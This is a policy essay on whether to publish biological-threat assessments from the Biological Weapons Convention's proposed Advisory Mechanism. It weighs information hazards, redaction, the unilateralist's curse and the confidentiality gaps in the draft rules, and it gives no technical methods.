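# Information hazards in public assessments of biological threats under the Biological Weapons Convention

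## The treaty, the proposed science body and the problem of describing threats

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the international treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. States could sign it from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons. States that join the BWC, called States Parties, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them, and to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful purposes. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the treaty's secretariat, describes the BWC as the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Comoros and Kiribati became the 188th and 189th States Parties in 2025, according to CBW Events, which publishes daily reports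 from BWC meetings.

The ban depends on purpose. Article I covers biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", in the treaty text that the National Academies reprint. It does not list forbidden organisms. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but the same culture becomes illegal if the state intends it for a weapon. Much of modern biology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes.

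The ban is worded broadly enough to cover biological weapons developed with genetic engineering or AI, whether or not its drafters foresaw those technologies in 1972. But the text alone doesn't show which new techniques are relevant to the treaty or how much easier they make it to violate, so someone has to keep reviewing the science.

Article XII of the BWC provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working, and it requires the review to take account of new scientific and technological developments. States Parties have usually held these Review Conferences every five years. Nine have taken place since 1980 and the tenth is due in 2027, according to UNODA's introduction to the treaty, *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022).

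The BWC has no inspectorate and few staff. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol that would have added verification began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* dates the US rejection of the draft to July of that year. The Implementation Support Unit has four staff, and the fourth post runs only until 2027 unless states extend it. UNODA puts the treaty's annual budget at just over 2.1 million US dollars. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has its own organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a standing board of scientific advisers.

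Scientific advice to the BWC has been correspondingly limited. In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) write that the convention has relied on ad hoc expert panels and on papers that governments chose to submit. Between the Eighth Review Conference in 2016 and the Ninth in 2022, only twelve States Parties and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc made up mostly of developing countries, submitted papers on science and technology or on how to organise advice about them.

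### The proposed Advisory Mechanism

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop a permanent science body and gave the drafting to a Working Group open to all States Parties. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) outlines an Advisory Mechanism with two standing parts. Every State Party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which would make a first, broad assessment of topics assigned by states. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would use that assessment to write a report with findings and recommendations. A temporary working group of at most 15 people could bring in outside specialists for questions that needed rarer knowledge. Members would serve as individual experts and work by consensus, with minority views on the record, but only the States Parties would decide policy.

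States disagreed about how often the experts should report. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, held on 18 August 2026, Russia cited Article XII to argue that reviewing science is the Review Conference's responsibility. The United Kingdom answered that holding five annual reports for one conference would undermine the value of the advice. A smaller group reached a compromise the next day, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Review Group would report to States Parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Yearly reporting is better for a government that wants early warning, but it also means describing a capability while it is still new, when defences against it may not yet exist.

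The Advisory Mechanism does not exist yet. The secretariat calculated that delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the Working Group's text, formally or informally, by the end of the August session. But no delegation is committed to any part of the text until all of them agree on the whole, and a single delegation can block that agreement. The Working Group opened its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Tenth Review Conference would then need to adopt its recommendations in 2027. The Working Group's Chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, warned in August against a result that merely starts another process, since States Parties might then have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, to put anything into effect.

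### Information hazards

The tasks in the 2025 draft include advising on scientific developments that could pose a significant risk of use against the treaty's purposes. The draft also provides for advice on beneficial developments, which few people worry about publishing. Advice on threats is more difficult to publish because, to warn governments usefully, the experts have to explain what has become possible and why it deserves attention, and some of what they write may help the people they are warning about.

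The usual term for this problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information could harm someone or help someone do harm. A false alarm about a weapon that could never work falls outside this definition, though it might do plenty of damage. A confidential report held by 189 foreign ministries does carry an information hazard, because it may leak.

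Bostrom sorts information hazards into many types and expressly declines to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. A passage that meets the definition therefore carries a risk that counts against publishing it, but publishing it may still be right.

A harmless invented case shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a town employs inspectors to stop bakers from selling stale bread as fresh, and a panel of retired bakers writes the inspectors a public report each year. This year's report contains the following:

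- Bakers can now make a stale loaf pass for a fresh one.
- This matters because inspectors test a loaf by squeezing it, and the treated loaves pass the test.
- To treat a loaf, wet the crust and put it in a hot oven for ten minutes.

The obvious solution is for the panel to remove the oven instructions and print the rest. An inspector needs to know that the trick exists and that squeezing no longer catches it. The recipe adds little for the inspector, but it is what a dishonest baker wants. Redaction, which means publishing a text with selected details removed, follows the same reasoning.

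But the separation is imperfect. A dishonest baker who learns only that the trick exists now knows it is worth spending an afternoon looking for it, and an experienced one will soon think of the oven. Explaining why the trick matters also reveals how the inspectors check. The inspectors will also want to know what to do if squeezing fails, which the edited report doesn't tell them. One good answer is to leave the loaf on the counter for a few hours and squeeze it again, because reheated bread soon goes hard. But if the report includes that advice, every baker in town can infer that the method involves reheating.

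In a real assessment, a laboratory method would take the place of the oven, and the stakes would be much higher. In both cases, how much a sentence helps depends on what its reader already knows and can do, so it matters who would read a BWC report.

### Who would read the reports

The intended readers are governments, which differ widely in how much they already know. A state with its own biodefence laboratories may know most of the science. The report gives it an agreed international judgement and shows where other countries' experts disagree. Such a state can also fill in much of what an editor has left out.

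Most states are not in that position. Forman and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of dual-use research of concern, the research whose results seem most open to misuse. CBW Events reports that some delegations in Geneva have just one person available most of the time, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes many delegations as short of people and money. At an August meeting that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) helped to convene, one lesson from other advisory bodies was that scientific advice has an impact only once someone has translated it for diplomats. A delegate with no laboratory to consult needs a clear account of what has changed, why it matters and what a government could do about it. Vague reports hurt these delegates most, because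 a poor state cannot fill the gaps as a well-equipped one can and so misses the warning.

Some scientists would learn from the reports that their own field now poses dangers, and would change how they work. Others would need evidence to check the experts' conclusions, often including the methods that a cautious editor would cut. Without that evidence, readers would have to take the panel's claims on trust, which is a lot to ask in a forum where states routinely suspect one another's motives. Journalists would report the most striking finding to a far larger audience than would read a UN document.

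A state with a hidden weapons programme might also read the report. It would already have laboratories and trained staff, so it may have little use for a recipe. It could learn more from the experts' judgement about which approaches to take seriously and which they think would be hard to detect. Such a state may well be a party to the treaty. The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's original parties and ran a vast secret programme for years afterwards. Under the present design, such a government would be entitled to a seat in the Review Group, so restricting a report to States Parties would not keep the report from it.

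A terrorist group is likely to have the opposite profile, with few trained people and poor facilities. A recipe would matter more to it, although written instructions leave out much of what people learn only by working in a lab. Even a heavily edited report could give such a group ideas about what to look into, because it lists what worries the experts.

A published BWC report may end up in the training data of AI systems, because developers gather text from the open internet in bulk. A model trained on the report could draw on it when answering someone who has never heard of the treaty, and could combine it with material from thousands of other documents. If the experts later took down a paragraph, existing copies of the model would keep whatever they had learned from it. BWC material is easy to gather, since the United Nations offers its transcript of the August meeting in formats made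 for software as well as for people.

### AI as subject and as reading aid

AI would be one of the main subjects the Advisory Mechanism has to assess. Opening the August session, Meyer pointed to recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and spoke of new security challenges alongside opportunities for medicine. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in a video address on 7 December that the same tools that promise breakthroughs are making biology's destructive capability more accessible and faster to unleash, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

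Naming a downloadable program in a public warning may bring a reader much closer to using it than naming a laboratory technique would, because carrying out a technique usually takes more than knowing it exists. UNIDIR reports that the research organisation RAND already applies a graded risk scale to AI-enabled biological tools, to flag the riskiest capabilities early without blanket restrictions on responsible research. Governments and developers would struggle to set priorities without some such grading, but public grades attached to named tools also show a malicious reader where to start.

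AI also changes what people can do with the finished report. The lone delegate from a small mission can ask a model to explain a technical passage in plain words, in the delegate's own language, and to suggest questions for the health ministry at home. This helps the governments that most need the advice. A hostile reader can also ask a model to supply what the editor removed. The model may refuse or get it wrong, but a committee deciding what to cut now has to consider what a person with a given training could work out with the help of an AI model, not just unaided. That includes models released years after the report, when nobody can withdraw the published text.

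## The reasoning for and against disclosure

Removing the recipe from a report addresses only one of the ways true information can do harm. Bostrom calls the recipe a data hazard, meaning specific data, such as a blueprint, that create a risk if they spread. An everyday example is the code for an office bicycle shed pinned to a noticeboard. An idea hazard can create a risk without such detail. If a pupil tells the class that it is possible to get two chocolate bars from the vending machine for the price of one, somebody will probably soon work out how.

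An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information makes harm more likely, even if the information is already public. Suppose a head teacher puts up a notice forbidding pupils to leave through the gap in the fence behind the gym. Anyone could have seen the gap, but most pupils learn of it from the notice. Bostrom takes this hazard seriously because a person who wants to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods. A list of the ones that worry experts shortens the search, and it becomes more useful to that person the better the experts are at finding the worst vulnerabilities, which is a problem for a body whose job is to find them.

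People also copy whole ways of working, which Bostrom calls a template hazard. An account of how a past weapons programme organised its staff could serve as a template even if it contained no secrets. A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. In Geneva, an expert who knows a surprising amount about one obscure toxin may lead other delegations to wonder why that expert's government has been studying it.

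Redaction helps mainly with data hazards. A committee that removes every method from a report still leaves the ideas and the emphasis, and removing those too would leave no warning. Heavy-handed suppression can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Why biology has no clean line

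Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that no one can list the dangerous facts of biology in advance and keep only those secret. Knowing how a common medicine works seems benign, but it could help someone who wants the medicine to fail. An alarming result may turn out to be useful because it prompts people to prepare. Biological knowledge also grows in small steps that build on published work, so a danger seldom comes from a single paper alone. The US rules on dual-use research that the paper discusses covered seven kinds of experiment on listed organisms, but Lewis and colleagues find it easy to imagine hazardous work that falls outside the rules.

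How dangerous a fact is also depends on whether the people likely to misuse it could discover it themselves. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, they probably already know the facts that are easy to discover, so publishing those facts helps defenders and adds little risk. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never make even an easy discovery on their own. Both kinds of attacker could read a BWC report.

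Lewis and colleagues suggest measuring information by how much more harm it makes possible than widely available information already does. They compare it to a piece of a puzzle, since it is less hazardous when many other pieces are missing. The piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous, and it may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Information also deserves extra care if it can substitute for a resource an attacker lacks, or if it is harmless today only because a technique is still expensive.

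Openness can do harm when someone misuses research published for good reasons, or learns from an expert's alarm which weapons to take seriously. Secrecy can do just as much harm. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was known. As a result, very few groups could work on a treatment, and the mistake went uncorrected until other laboratories received samples and found that an existing antitoxin worked.

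Secrecy may be most harmful when it is imposed late, because a public dispute over whether a paper should have appeared draws attention to the paper and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. Lewis and colleagues conclude that people should disclose hazardous information in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. This is sensible advice, but to follow it a committee has to estimate what both sides would do with and without the information.

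### Would someone find it anyway?

People who publish something sensitive often say that attackers would have learned it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this counterfactual possession in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on AI research that also draws on biology and nuclear engineering. Testing the claim requires estimating what an attacker would know, and by when, if nobody published. If an attacker would have learned the same thing six months later, the attacker gains six months from publication. The same test applies to defenders, who benefit little from a warning about a danger they already knew of.

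The attacker must also be able to use the information. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to most help attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what an author releases. In AI, a new scientific insight mostly helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, while ready-made code helps weaker teams, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train their own. A BWC report would also contain several kinds of information, so it could help readers at several levels of skill.

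Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular argument for disclosure, that some other scientist will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher in a field can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, everything gets published. They recommend asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. This seems right as a rule for a profession, but it is less convincing when the other publication is certain and close, because a committee that withholds a passage due to appear in a journal next week protects hardly anyone.

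The test is also easy to pass when authors apply it to their own work. *Risks of AI scientists*, a warning about AI systems that carry out research, defends its publication partly by arguing that others could already have identified the weaknesses it describes. That may well be correct, but people who have written a warning have an obvious interest in concluding that it should be published.

"Already public" can also mean many things. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, wrote that one contested experiment only demonstrated a capability that scientists already assumed. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, agreed that this was no secret to specialists. But he thought that most people would never have connected the separate results, and that news coverage then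 explained the connection to them.

Even if every source in a BWC report is public, the compilation might still help an attacker who would never have assembled it. Compiling scattered facts is valuable work because it requires choosing the few relevant ones out of millions, discarding false leads and putting the rest in order. A good scientific review does exactly this. Esvelt describes the repeated citing of public hazards as a tragedy of the commons, in which each citation seems nearly harmless but together they put dangerous details within everyone's reach. He deliberately left the citations out of the paragraph in which he introduced the problem.

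### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people know the same sensitive fact and any one of them could publish it, such facts will be published too often, even if everyone wants only the common good. Each person estimates, with some error, whether publishing would do more good than harm, and anyone who expects a benefit goes ahead. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the group, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, which is also why auction winners tend to overpay.

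If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful disclosure for a good one, and *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples, the true harm is as large as the typical error in judging it (one standard deviation), which makes *p* about 16 per cent. The chance of a wrong release is then 29 per cent with two people, about 50 per cent with four, and almost 99 per cent with 25, the planned size of the Reporting Committee. Colleagues who discuss the evidence don't err independently, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with every person added.

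*Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) applies the argument to biology, where one scientist in a hundred might be enough for disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from nuclear history. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

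The same arithmetic works in reverse when any one person can block a decision, because the most pessimistic member then decides and too little happens. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify, and the vetoes of the UN Security Council. The BWC's experts would work by consensus. If all 25 had to approve every sentence, and each had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a useful one, almost no useful sentences would be approved. Recording minority views, as the 2025 draft provides, would reduce this problem. Still, the committee could easily disclose too little in its official text while its members disclose too much elsewhere.

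One remedy is for the group to share its evidence, although that may spread the information in dispute. A majority vote also works well in the model. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, works well because height is unrelated to optimism. People who cannot consult one another can each set a higher threshold for publishing. Under the paper's assumptions, each person in a group of four should publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds the typical error in such estimates.

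Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably disapproved. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that older societies were so deferential that they benefited from a push towards unilateral action. Another essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse is not a general law of collective action, since people who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously.

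The better argument for consulting others before publishing a BWC report is that a committee can't withdraw information once it has published it. If the committee withholds something, it can still publish it the next year, though the delay can do harm if an attack comes in the meantime.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a few experts discover a danger that will become common knowledge in ten years even if they keep it secret. A defence takes four years to build, and somebody starts building it as soon as the danger is public. Each year that attackers know of the danger and the defence isn't ready, there is a 0.1% chance of an attack.

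If the experts publish now, attackers have four years before defenses are ready, and the total chance of an attack is about 0.4%. If the experts keep silent, the danger becomes public in year ten, defenders start work then, and attackers again have four years. The total chance is still about 0.4%, but the period of risk starts ten years later. That delay could help a lot if medicine improves in the meantime, or do harm if attackers' tools improve faster.

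Now suppose the experts warn the defenders in confidence. The defence is ready in year four, six years before attackers find out, so the risk is about zero. If the warning has a 30% chance of leaking immediately, the risk is 30% of 0.4%, or 0.12%. But if governments don't act on the warning, they are no better off in year ten than if the experts had kept silent.

Under these assumptions, a closed warning is never worse than publication, because even an immediate leak would have the same effect as publishing. The comparison changes if attackers already know of the danger and only the defenders do not.

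| What the experts do | Attackers learn when the public does | Attackers already know |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Keep silent | 0.4%, ten years later | 1.4% |
| Warn in confidence, defenders act, no leak | about 0 | 0.4% |
| Warn in confidence, defenders act, 30% chance of a leak at once | 0.12% | 0.4% |
| Warn in confidence, nobody acts | 0.4%, ten years later | 1.4% |

When attackers already have the information, silence gives them fourteen years without a defence in place, because defenders take ten years to find out and four more to build one. A confidential warning is only as good as publication even if defenders act on it, and a leak no longer matters. Publication is therefore better if there is any chance that governments would ignore a private warning but act on a public one. If that chance is one in five, the risk is 0.6% with a confidential warning and 0.4% with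 publication. Confidentiality may also slow work on the defence, as it did with the botulinum toxin. If a smaller group of laboratories needed eight years instead of four, the risk would be 0.8% even if every government acted on the warning.

Publishing has the opposite effect if no defence is possible and attackers do not yet have the information. It then gives them ten extra years, which adds about one percentage point of risk and does not improve security. Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV, which still has no vaccine, as an example of a virus that is hard to prepare for. They also point out that knowing how to make a weapon may do little to help people protect themselves against it, just as the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

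Habits from computer security transfer poorly to biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to its users automatically. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) explains that the US cybersecurity agency may publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Millett doubts that such a deadline suits biosecurity weaknesses, some of which may have no fix. He writes that disclosure need not be binary, and he still wants people to report weaknesses to those who make the tools and to the policymakers who need to know.

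### The case for openness

Almost everyone who would read a BWC report wants to prevent disease. Few people want to carry out a biological attack, and even fewer could. A public warning also reaches defenders whom nobody would have thought to contact, such as a veterinary laboratory with an unusual collection of samples or a student choosing a subject. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open-source software with military defences. Outsiders who can read a program's code find and repair its flaws, whereas an army that published a map of its minefields would get little useful advice in return. Biological defence often resembles open-source software in this respect, because the relevant knowledge is spread over thousands of institutions and no government holds all of it.

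Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, are very concerned about a dangerous subset of research, but they judge that more openness in most of biology is likely to improve the world's ability to deal with biological threats. Openness makes science more reliable, which people need to develop vaccines and respond to outbreaks.

Even if disclosure informs many defenders, one attacker may be enough to cause harm, and the defenders help only if they can build a defense in time. This argument against disclosure is weaker if the attacker didn't need the report, because withholding it then mainly limits the number of defenders.

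Secrecy can also let a closed panel remain confident and wrong for years, because the people who could correct it never see its reasoning. The panel may also be biased about what needs hiding. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so it is unsurprising that they regard publication as a danger. Kantrowitz thought that a country that was open in peacetime would end up stronger, even militarily. The case for having outsiders check a panel's claims about new weapons does not depend on accepting that view.

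Secrecy would also create suspicion between states, because the convention's prohibitions depend on the purpose of the work and there are no inspectors to verify it. If a few governments circulate confidential studies of new ways to cause disease, a neighbouring state cannot tell whether the studies are for defence or for weapons research. It may start its own secret study as a precaution, which will look equally suspicious to the other governments. A public report gives all states the same text to debate.

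Poorer states have the most to lose from closed reporting because they rely on what others publish, and by the counterfactual test they are the defenders disclosure helps most. Confidential systems tend to favour institutions that have already earned trust, and Smith and Sandbrink warn that judging applicants by their track record may conflict with fair global access. A health ministry that has never received a confidential warning could be refused one because it has no record of handling sensitive biology.

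Bostrom also uses his concept of information hazards to argue for openness. Norms of truthful reporting are valuable and fragile, and each convenient exception weakens them. The risk that people will learn to treat concealment as normal is therefore itself an information hazard, and may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising policy of free inquiry. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that their framework covers only security. Publication that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worthwhile if it benefits science, economic growth or public control over research.

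These are strong reasons for publishing an assessment's conclusions, its grounds and any dissent. They are weaker reasons for publishing laboratory methods. But the methods cannot always be separated from the rest. In the botulinum case, the researchers withheld a detail that other laboratories needed to check whether the alarm was justified and to work on a treatment.

### Questions that need evidence

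The ranking of the options in the worked example depends on what attackers already know, which reasoning alone cannot establish. A committee also has to guess when others would rediscover a danger, and it has little evidence because scientists who find something alarming and keep quiet leave no record. Historical and experimental evidence is needed to judge whether attackers learn from public warnings and how likely a confidential report is to leak from its many recipients. How often governments act on a warning that their voters never hear about is just as uncertain, and in the example the risk is either almost zero or 0.4% depending on the answer.

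Halving the invented 0.1% would halve every figure in the table but leave their order unchanged. It would also reduce how much openness is worth giving up, because secrecy would still do the same harm to science and to trust between states. Even people who agreed on all the probabilities could disagree about how to weigh that everyday harm against a small chance of a catastrophe.

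## What the treaty and the draft rules say about openness

No article of the BWC requires states to publish scientific assessments or to keep them secret. Governments that expect every member to see the same report base this expectation on articles written for other purposes and on customs that have developed around the treaty's meetings.

### Articles X and XII

Article X comes closest to promising openness. States Parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of biological agents and toxins, and have the right to take part in it. They must also apply the convention so as to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development, as the BWC Working Group recalls in its October 2025 draft.

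The promise covers information for peaceful use. In a threat report, that would include a passage on how to detect or treat a disease, but not one that could only help someone build a weapon. Sharing the second kind might breach Article III, which forbids states to assist anyone in acquiring biological weapons. Most passages that a committee would argue about fall between these two. A health ministry could cite the treaty to request a withheld detail that it says it needs to check its diagnostic tests, and another government could cite the treaty to oppose the request on the grounds that the same detail would help an attacker.

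Earlier Review Conferences did not resolve this. Six of them noted that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers of scientific knowledge for permitted purposes. Three of the six also called for effective national export controls.

The argument was still going on in August 2026. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the plenary on 20 August, the United States proposed a sentence encouraging states to note that national controls on transfers, including transfers of "scientific and technical information", help prevent the spread of biological weapons. Belarus asked who would decide whether such measures were justified. China and Iran wanted a neighbouring sentence on national regulations to mention Article X. France answered that a state could hardly comply with the whole convention while ignoring one of its articles.

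The next day delegations agreed on a passage that recalls earlier understandings about restrictions on transfers and urges states not to hamper peaceful cooperation. They left the sentence on national regulations open, and according to the United Nations transcript, a small group was still looking for somewhere else to put the American proposal. These paragraphs are mainly about trade and sanctions, but they suggest how delegations in Geneva might react to a redacted report. A government that regards export controls as discrimination may well see redaction the same way, especially if the experts who favour it come from countries with advanced laboratories.

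Article XII supports a different argument for sharing. It makes the Review Conference, where every State Party has a seat, responsible for taking account of new science, and delegates can't do that properly if some of them haven't read the report. The BWC also has only one class of member, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Because the conference works by consensus, a state that had received a less detailed report than others could refuse to adopt anything that relied on the fuller version.

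All this supports treating governments equally, but not necessarily publishing the report. A report sent only to the 189 governments would satisfy both articles about as well as a public one. Giving selected governments a fuller version, which is one form of tiered access, would be harder to reconcile with them. If selection depended on having secure laboratories and experienced staff, the states left with the shorter version would mostly be the ones that Article X is supposed to help.

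### What the BWC publishes by habit

The pressure to publish comes mainly from custom. The Working Group's official documents go on the BWC website and the UN's public document system. The United Nations webcasts the plenaries, and thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended the BWC Meeting of States Parties in December 2025.

Even unfinished drafts are public. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, a catalogue of the group's papers, lists fourteen versions of the draft report after October 2025, the latest being Rev.7 of 27 August 2026. Publishing drafts is useful in a negotiation because it lets absent delegations and outsiders follow the changes. It would be unwise for the Advisory Mechanism to do the same with threat assessments, because anyone could find a deleted sentence by comparing two versions, and the deletion would show that the experts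 thought the sentence dangerous.

Delegates also do a lot of work in private. Small groups negotiated in closed meetings for most of 20 August and then brought their results to the plenary, according to CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026). On the final afternoon, Australia's delegate said a small delegation cannot be in every room at once, and asked for time to study a text the delegation was seeing for the first time. Closed meetings can exclude people unintentionally, and a delegation of one would have more trouble than Australia's.

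In 1986 BWC States Parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Each government decides whether to publish its declaration or share it only with other States Parties. Not all states submit one. The October 2025 draft calls complete reporting an "ultimate objective" and would encourage states that find the forms difficult to submit them in stages. It also proposes training courses and an easier electronic platform. Delegations had agreed on the whole section about these declarations by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

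The declarations show that states will accept a restricted document as long as every member can read it. Under the draft, a proposed database of the help that states could offer after a biological attack would likewise be accessible to States Parties. But a declaration has a single owner, so it is clear who may release it, whereas a scientific report would have up to 25 authors and serve 189 governments, and any of them might claim a say in its release.

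### The October 2025 draft, rule by rule

The draft decision on the Advisory Mechanism comes with terms of reference and a set of regulations. Under paragraph 4 of the terms, findings and recommendations "may be posted online", and the Implementation Support Unit may distribute them "as appropriate". The paragraph permits publication but doesn't require it, and it doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. It also doesn't mention the evidence behind the findings, so the experts could publish a conclusion with or without it.

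The "may" in paragraph 4 is probably deliberate, because delegates in Geneva take such verbs seriously. On 21 August they argued over whether a separate advisory group on international cooperation "may", "should" or "will" write a factual report. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States and Germany wanted "may" and Iran wanted a firm obligation. The delegates did not settle the question.

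However, a report could become public without anyone using paragraph 4. Under paragraph 16, the Reporting Committee presents its annual report to the next Meeting of States Parties, along with the Review Group's broad review. Papers for such meetings normally go on the public document system, so presenting the report would probably make it public unless states agreed to handle it differently.

The regulations are stricter about meetings than about documents. Rule 8, headed "Confidentiality", is a single sentence that requires the experts to deliberate in closed sessions. It doesn't cover drafts, notes or emails. Rule 3 bars observers unless the Chair of the Advisory Mechanism has approved them in writing, except that a State Party without an expert in the Review Group can send an observer by giving seven days' notice. The rule therefore keeps out journalists and uninvited scientists and would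 make access harder for a terrorist group, but it doesn't keep out a State Party with a hidden weapons programme.

The Review Group's closed meetings could also be large. If every state took up its place, 189 experts or observers would hear the discussions, along with UN staff and interpreters for six languages. If, for illustration, each person who saw a sensitive passage had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among the 25 members of the Reporting Committee would be 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 per cent. With 189 people it would be about 85 per cent. The true rate might be far lower, and people who know a matter is serious may be more careful. But information that would be fairly safe with the committee could be quite unsafe with the Review Group, and the draft makes no distinction between the two bodies.

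Under paragraph 29, experts "should be required" to disclose conflicts of interest and to give assurances of confidentiality "as appropriate". The paragraph does not specify what is confidential or how long the duty lasts. It refers readers to the regulations for details of the code of conduct, but the code contains no duty of confidentiality.

Rule 7.3(d) of the code bans the use of knowledge gained from the Advisory Mechanism for purposes contrary to the convention, which implies that members might learn something dangerous. Like Article I, which permits or prohibits a culture of bacteria depending on what its owner intends to do with it, the rule applies a purpose test. That test works well in a laboratory, where the owner and the user are usually the same, but less well for information, because an expert can share a dangerous fact with the best intentions and not know who will eventually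 use it. Rule 7.3(d) would cover a member who helped a weapons programme, but it would not clearly cover one who mentioned a finding in a lecture to make students take biosecurity seriously.

Under Rule 9, the Chair and Vice-Chairs can suspend or dismiss a member who breaks the code of conduct, but the code doesn't mention confidentiality either. They would therefore have to argue that the lecturer had breached a more general duty, such as acting in good faith for the advisory process. Dismissal also wouldn't recover the information already disclosed.

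### What would happen to a sensitive finding

The draft has no classification scheme, no procedure for handling a finding that looks dangerous, and no one assigned to decide what to cut. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by contrast, has written confidentiality rules. The BWC draft does address secrecy in its passage on investigating alleged violations, which calls for a careful balance with protecting sensitive national security information and proprietary rights. Governments and companies own those secrets and can be relied on to defend them in a negotiation, but no one owns an information hazard assembled from public papers, so no party naturally argues for keeping it confidential.

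Suppose a member of the Reporting Committee realises in January that two published results, read together, make a known danger much easier to cause. The Review Group would normally meet within 90 days of the previous Meeting of States Parties, which is usually held in December. The committee would then hold its two three-day meetings, and its report would go to the next Meeting of States Parties, eleven months after the discovery. The draft doesn't specify whether the member should wait for a closed session, email the other 24 members or speak to the Chair alone. The Chair approves observers and deals with misconduct but has no stated power over dangerous content.

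If the committee needs a specialist's opinion, it can recommend a temporary working group. The Chair then proposes the group to all States Parties under a silence procedure, so the proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline. Because the proposal must name a specific issue, the committee's experts would have to tell every government what they were worried about before they knew whether the danger was real.

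It is also unclear whether they could move quickly. In February 2026 the Chair of the Working Group, Ambassador Meyer, suggested that members of a temporary group should get 60 days' notice of a meeting, or less in an emergency. Russia's delegate asked what an emergency could be in a purely scientific body and said that nothing in science can change in a month, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Russia and Cuba wanted States Parties to decide on any exception. The United States, backed by Canada, Australia, Pakistan, Norway and South Korea, preferred to let the group's members agree to meet sooner. That seems more sensible, because if the finding concerned a newly released AI tool, many people could download it within a month.

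The draft requires reports to include "different and any minority views", which protects members from being silenced and lets readers see where the science is uncertain. This rule could cause trouble when members disagree about leaving out a detail. If 24 members want to omit it and one believes the report is misleading without it, that member is entitled to a recorded dissent but may be unable to explain the dissent without giving the detail. The draft doesn't say whose view prevails.

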